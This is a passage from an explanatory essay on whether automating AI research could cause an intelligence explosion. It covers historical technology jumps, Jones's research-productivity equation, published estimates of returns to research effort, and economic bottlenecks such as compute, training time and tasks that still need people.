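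For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the advance had departed from it.

The study found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14.

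| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
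| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

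(The first cable worked for only about a month, which is why the second also counts as a jump.)

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. This is much higher than the rate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the collection is probably heavily skewed. *A prior for technological discontinuities* makes a rough estimate from a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have big jumps. If a closer look confirmed a third of those as large and robust, the rate would be 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, and the essay suggests that even this may be too high.

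*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found about one large, robust jump per thousand years in the average trend it studied. Taken literally, that gives a trend a 2 per cent chance of such a jump in any given twenty years, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

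The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Anyone following both speed and range could have seen the jump coming. AI might jump in the same way if it were already far ahead of people in most of the abilities needed for a job and lacked only one.

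Many of the jumps were also in things that mattered less than they seemed to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as other explosives, but Grace found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as its size, averaged two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in what people are trying to improve.

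The size of British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400, so whether something counts as a jump depends partly on which curve one expected. Ship size did not keep following the curve, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

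Two of the 38 trends were about AI. Chess program ratings did not jump by even ten years' worth of progress at any point between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition by a wide margin. But the image recognition record before AlexNet covered only two years, and two trends are too few to show that AI progress as a whole is smooth.

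Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Growth rates changed sharply in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After the new superconductor of 1987, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace thinks this pattern needs checking, but if it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

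### What language models have changed

Language models have weakened the idea that AI would be nearly useless until someone made a key discovery. They were somewhat useful even when they were poor at most tasks, and each generation could do more. For years they have been better than most people at some kinds of work and worse at others, which is also evidence against AI suddenly crossing the whole range of human ability. Because the companies already run their models on huge numbers of chips, a new model usually replaces one that was nearly as good, as AI Impacts' audio player did.

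Revenue gives a rough way to estimate how strongly the absence of a jump favours the gradualist view. Suppose someone who expects a sudden jump thinks general AI systems will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year just before it, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If such systems reach $100 billion a year without a jump, four of the six steps have passed, an outcome this person gave a one-in-three chance. If gradualists had always expected revenue to get that high, the odds should move in their favour by a factor of three.

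A believer in the missing idea can reply that language models are the wrong kind of AI, so their earnings aren't evidence about the right kind. Their steady progress would then be largely irrelevant, just as we would have learned little about aeroplanes from better airships. But this reply becomes less convincing as language models take over more of the work that was supposed to need the missing idea.

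The history of AI systems doesn't rule out a better, undiscovered design, and the human case still suggests that one could exist. The advantages of copying and speed also remain, and AI companies haven't yet fully benefited from them because people still set the direction of research and check the results. Public releases also don't reveal how gradual progress is inside a company. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale, and a company that used such a prototype for its own research could make several advances before its customers saw the first.

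## Automated researchers and diminishing returns

The modern form of Good's argument is based on the number of researchers rather than a measure of intelligence. If AI systems could do all the work of an AI company's research staff, better algorithms would let the company run more of them on the same chips, and the larger workforce would find more improvements. This loop could still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the workforce. Several groups have tried to estimate from past data which would grow faster. In most of their central estimates it is the workforce, though often by a small margin and with a wide range of error.

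### From human to automated researchers

The usual equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote it to describe growth in whole economies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls it the benchmark model of how research produces ideas. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the pace.

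The parallel-work parameter, λ, describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The other exponent, β, describes diminishing returns. If β is 0, the same team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team improves it by the same amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

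Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

g = δL^λ/A^β

If the company never hires anyone, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom rises with every improvement, so the growth rate keeps falling. With β at 0.5, for example, it has halved by the time the software is four times as efficient. For steady growth, the company has to hire fast enough that L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.5 and the staff grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency can keep growing by about 15 per cent a year.

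Automated researchers change where the extra staff comes from. The number that a company can run is its compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The company's chips are fixed, so δC^λ is a constant and the equation is again a power law, with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while diminishing returns divide it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r is above 1.

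This means that each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, as in Yudkowsky's chip-design story. If λ is 1, r is about 1.7 when each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, and about 0.63 when each takes three times as much.

### Four years of research

The table shows an example with λ = 0.75. Efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

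| Who does the research | β | r | p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in fixed numbers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| AI | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 9.4 | 16 |
| AI | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 |
| AI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.2 | 16 | 256 | infinite |

Research is equally difficult in the top and bottom rows, so the whole difference between them comes from the workforce growing along with the software. In the bottom row, the growth rate has doubled after two years. After about 3.6 years, it is ten times its starting value, and the software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start. After one year, though, the three automated cases are still fairly similar.

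All four rows start at the same speed, which is unrealistic because full automation would probably suddenly increase the workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months. It suggests, as a rough figure, that the doubling time might fall to a month or two soon after full automation.

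Progress could then be very fast for a while even if r were below 1, because r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation, not how fast it is at first. In one of the report's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows from the start. Even so, the first five doublings take about ten months in total and make the software roughly 30 times as efficient.

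### Estimating r from the past

Economists have good evidence that β is above zero. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. It found that maintaining the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development takes much more research than it used to.

The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't tell us whether r is above or below 1. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but r was still far above 1. In the chip figures that Thorstad used to argue against Bostrom, each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of chip capacity, so r was about 5. Forethought reports the same figure for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, and about 7 for computer hardware over a longer period, though it warns that both may be too high.

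Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how much less computing a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The research effort behind that progress is harder to measure. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers in three subfields of AI as a stand-in for research effort. They then calculated which values of λ and β best fit these counts and existing estimates of software progress. An earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) used the same general approach and included computer chess.

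The table gives these results and some others. The ranges are 90 or 95 per cent intervals, and a dash means the source reports no interval.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Chan and colleagues |
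| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | – | Forethought |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |

All the central estimates except the one for chess are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Chess also has some of the best data, because chess programs have had ratings for decades and researchers can follow their progress year by year. For the three AI subfields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume that progress was steady. Chess programs are less like today's leading AI systems than language models are, so the chess result doesn't outweigh the others, but it is a reason to be cautious about them.

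Forethought adjusts the estimates of r for things they leave out. Better fine-tuning and better tools around a model multiply the gains from better training methods, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. This gives Forethought's best guess that r is between 1 and 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was also growing. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

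### One company's record

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without using papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew at about 85 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and its spending on compute grew at about 130 per cent. They estimate that the training efficiency of language models improved at about 110 per cent a year. If r is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff, it is about 1.3.

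But the staff also had far more computing power each year. Ho and Whitfill count both, giving computing power a weight of two-thirds because that is roughly its share of research spending. By that measure, research effort grew about 115 per cent a year, and r falls to about 0.96. So r for the same company is above or below 1 depending on whether computing power counts as part of the research. If progress also needs more and more computing power for experiments, a simple correction divides all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates by three, which puts them below 1.

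Both methods also miss research done elsewhere. A count of language papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academics whose work the company used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in total effort and raise the estimate of r. But including more subfields would also bring in many papers that did nothing for language models, and there is no obvious way to decide which subfields to count.

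### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes p 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency today.

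The pace is ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. To be cautious, the group adds up the time for nine and gets about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They say this estimate depends on r staying constant and on no other bottleneck appearing.

Progress is fairly ordinary for most of those 17 months, which makes the conclusion less dramatic than it may sound. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the same eight and a half doublings would take just over three years. Much of the acceleration comes near the end, so the size of the burst depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The next table uses the same assumptions and supposes that progress continues unhindered until that limit.

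| Improvement before the limit | Time to reach it | Time at a steady 4.5 months per doubling | Final pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 15.8 months | 2.5 years | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 17.7 months | 3.7 years | 15 times |
| 1 million times | 18.9 months | 7.5 years | about 220 times |

If the limit were a hundredfold improvement, the burst would compress two and a half years into about 16 months, which few people would call an explosion. If the limit were a millionfold improvement, the last thousandfold would take only about five weeks.

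Nobody knows where the limit is. Forethought gives two reasons to think it is well above the first fully automated researchers. Humans are probably the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible. The first automated researchers will also probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could use much less. These are good reasons to doubt that the limit is just above the human level, but they don't show how much better software could get on a fixed set of chips. The figures in the table also depend on r staying the same up to the limit. If r fell gradually, the burst would start to fade much earlier.

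The 17-month figure also depends on more than r. How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r is their ratio. Ho and Whitfill say the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents well separately. They also say it is unrealistic that their method puts λ above 1. If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although adding people to a project usually leads to some duplicated effort.

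If r stays the same but λ is lower, acceleration takes longer. The pace becomes ten times as fast after 23 months with λ at 1, and after 44 months with λ at 0.5. With λ at 0.5, software would also have to become about 15 million times as efficient to reach that pace, so it would be more likely to reach a limit first.

Uncertainty about r matters even more. According to Tadepalli, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson and Thomas Houlden on the speed and size of such an explosion put r for computer vision at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and λ is 1, the pace becomes ten times as fast after about ten months when r is 3.6, and after about three years when r is 1.2. When r is 0.4, the second doubling takes a year and the third takes three years, so there is no explosion.

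### How many researchers would there be?

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, which the group treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

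The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Forethought points out that they may cost more at first. The first AI to match an expert might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what the expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people, about as many researchers as the leading companies employ now. But the cost would fall as the software improved. Chan and colleagues expect that even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

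If a company went from a few thousand researchers to a few million, Jones's equation predicts that its progress would become much faster. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast if λ is 1.40, and about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months is cautious in this respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out this jump.

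Jones's equation was also never meant for changes of this size. Economists have tested it mostly where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which extra researchers help less if their number is too large for the current state of the software. Ho and Whitfill think this deals with the problem, but it is harder to fit to data.

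### Progress that came with more chips

All the estimates of r come from years in which AI companies were also getting much more computing power, and many software improvements work better at a larger scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a great deal of computing in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If researchers had only had the computers of 2012, the transformer would have saved less computing, and measured software progress would have been slower.

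A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues indicates how large this effect could be. They retrained older language models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the size of today's systems. According to Tadepalli, the innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes a factor of only about 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year over the 11 years. Dividing that annual rate by the recent growth rate of staff at AI companies would put r at only about 0.1.

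That is too pessimistic as a forecast. An AI company would keep the chips it has, so it would still benefit from every improvement that works at today's scale, and it might find more. But as computers grew, researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale, and a fixed set of chips would give them no new scale to explore. Josephson also reports, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the algorithms that help most at scale take the most computing to find and check. Chan and colleagues agree that growing compute has probably biased the estimates of r upwards, though they list other influences that could have biased them downwards.

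### Many weak researchers or one excellent one

Jones's equation adds up research effort as if it were interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford. If adding more people can't make up for weaker ability, the same is probably true of AI systems, and running a million copies of a mediocre system might not help much.

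He therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve quickly enough, and the slower of the two limits how fast progress can become.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit total research. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI work would multiply total research by only about six. If only capability improves, the company has the same number of automated researchers and has to spread them over more tasks.

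Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each part. For capability, he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From the lengths of 96 tasks people completed for METR, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1.

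The 60 per cent figure matters a lot here, but it is based on little data. Tadepalli gets it from the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. Research projects often last for months, so he has to assume that long projects follow the same pattern as these much shorter tasks.

He measures efficiency with four estimates of how quickly software reduces the computing needed for a fixed level of performance. Their weighted average is an improvement of 92 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The staff of leading AI companies grew at about 86 per cent a year, so r comes to 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The result depends heavily on which estimate he uses. The highest, based on the falling price of answering a set of hard science questions, would make r about 1.36. The lowest, 9 per cent a year, excludes the changes that depend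 on scale.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49 per cent of them. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor and his ranges only try to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold progress back, as it did in 80 per cent of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

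The number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a company can run its AI, but the earlier estimates of r for AI are based on how efficiently it can train one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the two give similar values of r. More efficient training can produce a more capable system on the same chips. To fit this into their model, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

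Tadepalli's model still has a version of the problem he set out to fix, because it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within any single task. Many adequate attempts can therefore replace one outstanding one. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but choosing which ideas to pursue is itself a task in AI research, and it may be where Radford differs most from a first-year student. As Tadepalli acknowledges, the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than anyone has now. It also never reaches full automation, because people always do some share of the work, however small.

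His objection can also support an explosion. If a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace an excellent one, the first millions of automated researchers may achieve less than their number suggests, but making them more capable would help more than adding more of them. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason r might be higher than estimated. Ho and Whitfill note that r could also be lower, because intelligence, though it may be very valuable in research, has plausibly grown much more slowly than the efficiency figures these estimates use to measure progress.

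## Bottlenecks, and the wider loops that could relieve them

The research equation in the last section counts only researchers. An AI company also needs chips for experiments, months to train each new model, and people for whatever work AI can't yet do. Copying the automated researchers doesn't provide more of any of these. Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth mostly point to shortages like these. The main reply is that AI could help end the shortages by improving chips and earning the money to buy more of them.

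### How far one input can replace another

A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a factory with 100 frames and 200 wheels gains nothing from a thousand extra frames. Most inputs are less rigid than that. A farmer who is short of land can get somewhat more out of it by using more fertiliser. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For two inputs, X and Z, it is

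σ = (% rise in X/Z) ÷ (% rise in the price of Z relative to X)

If staff become 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing, and a company responds by using 5 per cent more computing per employee, σ is 0.5. When σ is constant and the two inputs matter equally, output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This formula is undefined at σ = 1, where output is instead √(XZ). The table shows how output changes as X grows from 1 while Z stays at 1.

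| X rises to | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and output has a ceiling however much X grows. In this example, even an infinite amount of X would only double output, and the first tenfold increase brings most of that gain. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

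### Slow sectors and fast ones

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) use this distinction to work out when automation would lead to a singularity. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, and build on an observation by the economist William Baumol. As farms became more productive, food became cheaper, but people didn't eat much more of it. Instead, they spent a growing share of their income on things that had improved more slowly, such as many services. So an economy can become extremely good at some things while its growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

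In their model, production and research consist of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and σ between tasks is below 1. The result depends on how far automation goes.

| What machines take over | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| Some research tasks, and then no more | Research gets a one-off boost, but long-run growth stays the same |
| A constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year | Growth settles at a higher steady rate |
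| All production, while technology improves at a steady rate | Growth keeps speeding up, but output is finite on every date |
| All research | Output becomes infinite in finite time |

In the second case, growth continues because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If a hundred researchers share a hundred tasks, they can put two people on each remaining task once machines have taken over half of them, and four once they have taken over three-quarters.

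The requirements are much weaker if σ is exactly 1, because partial automation can then cause a singularity. In one of the paper's examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output becomes infinite if 1 per cent more ideas raises output by more than half a per cent. If σ is above 1, the model explodes even without AI, because ordinary machines could replace researchers altogether. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to assume that σ is below 1.

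### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the three and the author of the 1995 research equation, has since tried to measure how much these slow tasks matter. In a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call them weak links. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

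(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The next table applies this formula to three shares.

| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (half of the work people are paid for) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value and count thinking as a third of the economy. On those assumptions, making thinking free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth. However, the formula is for an economy where people stay in their old jobs. The gain would be larger if the people who had done the thinking moved to the remaining tasks.

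The draft also argues that although machines in America have improved much faster than people since 1950, this helped growth mainly because businesses kept giving machines new tasks. It estimates that if businesses had used better machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with both production and research open to automation. If machines improve as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, and eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. In the slower version, the results are almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people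 always keep 3 per cent of them. Growth eventually explodes if machines do everything, but ends up at about half a per cent a year if people keep that share.

These figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks each industry automated each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum figure for how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

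Their simulations also cover the whole economy, including work such as rewiring houses and looking after dementia patients. AI research is mostly digital, so it may have fewer weak links, or lose them sooner. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that thinking has weak links too, since a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still decides which matrix to invert. The strength of the bottlenecks has to be estimated field by field. Benjamin Jones (2025), who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, proposes this in a model of how much AI could speed up research.

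### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company with a fixed set of chips can train only so many. If it replaced a thousand researchers with a million automated ones, each would have at most a thousandth as much compute for experiments. The automated researchers would also need some of the chips to run on. They could make up for some of this by choosing experiments more carefully, keeping them small, or stopping them early when they were going badly.

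In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, tried to estimate how well research labour and compute can replace each other at AI companies. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. If experiments don't have to grow along with the leading models, labour and compute are substitutes, and a larger automated workforce could keep progress accelerating on the same chips. If experiments must grow in proportion to the leading models, labour and compute are complements. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

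The same budgets can support both answers, depending on whether the size of an experiment is held fixed or grows with the largest models. A fixed amount of computation gets cheaper every year, so companies that spend a rising share of their budgets on it appear to be switching to a cheaper substitute. But an experiment at a tenth of the scale of the largest model gets more expensive as the largest models grow. By that measure, the companies appear to need something they have to keep buying even as its price rises.

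Nobody has yet established which description is more accurate. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve those predictions. Automated researchers could help improve them, so the need for large experiments might shrink just as those experiments became most expensive.

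### Months of training

A new idea for training models has its full effect only when a company trains a new model with it. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In their estimate that progress would become ten times as fast in 17 months, the third doubling of efficiency takes about 2.6 months, and each later doubling takes less. Software would then improve faster than the company could build the improvements into a new model.

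This would slow the loop, but it wouldn't necessarily stop it. If every run takes three months and each new model uses training methods four times as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 256-fold in a year. This is only exponential growth, but it is much faster than any growth recorded in AI software.

The company could also use part of each gain to shorten the next run. With methods four times as efficient, a run half as long still gives the new model twice as much effective training as the old one. If the company did this every time, the runs would take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, totalling less than six months. But the researchers would have to find each fourfold improvement in half the time the previous one took, and testing models and repairing failed runs might not get quicker at the same rate. Progress could still be very rapid even if runs could not get shorter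 than some fixed minimum.

Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. A company can make an existing model cheaper to run, give it better tools, or repeatedly train it further. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods could go. They would be least useful if the important advances were new designs that a company could use only by starting again.

Data could also cause delays. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. Companies increasingly train models on the models' own successful attempts at problems. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly, and AI research has many such tasks. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment that takes months.

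### The tasks left over

Suppose AI can do 95 per cent of AI research in unlimited quantities, but people have to do the remaining 5 per cent. A company can move all its researchers to those tasks, which then get 20 times as much human attention. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, like making bicycle frames and wheels, total research rises 20-fold. It rises more if tasks can partly substitute for one another, by about 70-fold if σ, which measures how easily they do so, is 0.3, and by 400-fold if σ is 0.5. If people have to do half of the tasks instead, the three increases are only 2-fold, 2.7-fold and 4-fold.

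Once research reaches this ceiling, adding more AI doesn't speed it up. A fixed number of people again limits progress, which slows as improvements become harder to find. Needing humans for even a small share of the work could therefore turn a lasting acceleration into a burst followed by a slowdown. The burst might still be enormous if that share were 1 per cent, and barely noticeable if it were 50 per cent.

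Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might lack, for example, research "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. The share can also change. AI that can't choose good research projects this year might be able to next year, particularly if the company has put most of its effort into removing that last bottleneck.

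### Adding up the loops

The arguments so far assume a fixed supply of chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how AI could pay for more chips. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does $20 worth of work in that hour, its owner can use the profit to buy more chips. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI workers, and can also train better ones. The leading companies' computing power has grown about three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue about four- to fivefold. This fits the argument, although investors as well as customers have paid for the chips.

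Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with research on software, chips and other technology. Suppose the effective number of AI workers rises by 1 per cent. Their work eventually brings a further rise by four routes, and growth is explosive if the four add up to more than 1 per cent:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

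Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over. The letters stand for producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A). Each β stands for diminishing returns in its field, as in the last section, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings.

The first term covers AI workers who produce things to sell, which pays for more chips. The second and third cover research that gets more AI labour out of each chip or each dollar spent on chips. The last covers better technology that raises output throughout the economy, and dividing by 1 − α adds the output gained by investing some of that increase in ordinary machines and buildings. If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the condition becomes 1/β_S > 1, which is the previous section's requirement that r be above 1, with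 λ set to 1.

The rounded weights in this table reproduce the paper's thresholds.

| Where AI does the work | Weight | Contribution if AI does 10% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 | 0.1 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.5 |
| Other research | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 7.5, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 1/7.5, or about 13 per cent. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent, and if it works only in hardware research, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Hardware matters so much because r for chips has been about 5, as the last section reported.

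The 13 per cent figure is surprisingly low, and it depends on setting σ to exactly 1. With σ at 0.5, the weak-links formula implies that even infinite productivity at 13 per cent of tasks would produce a one-time increase in output of about 15 per cent.

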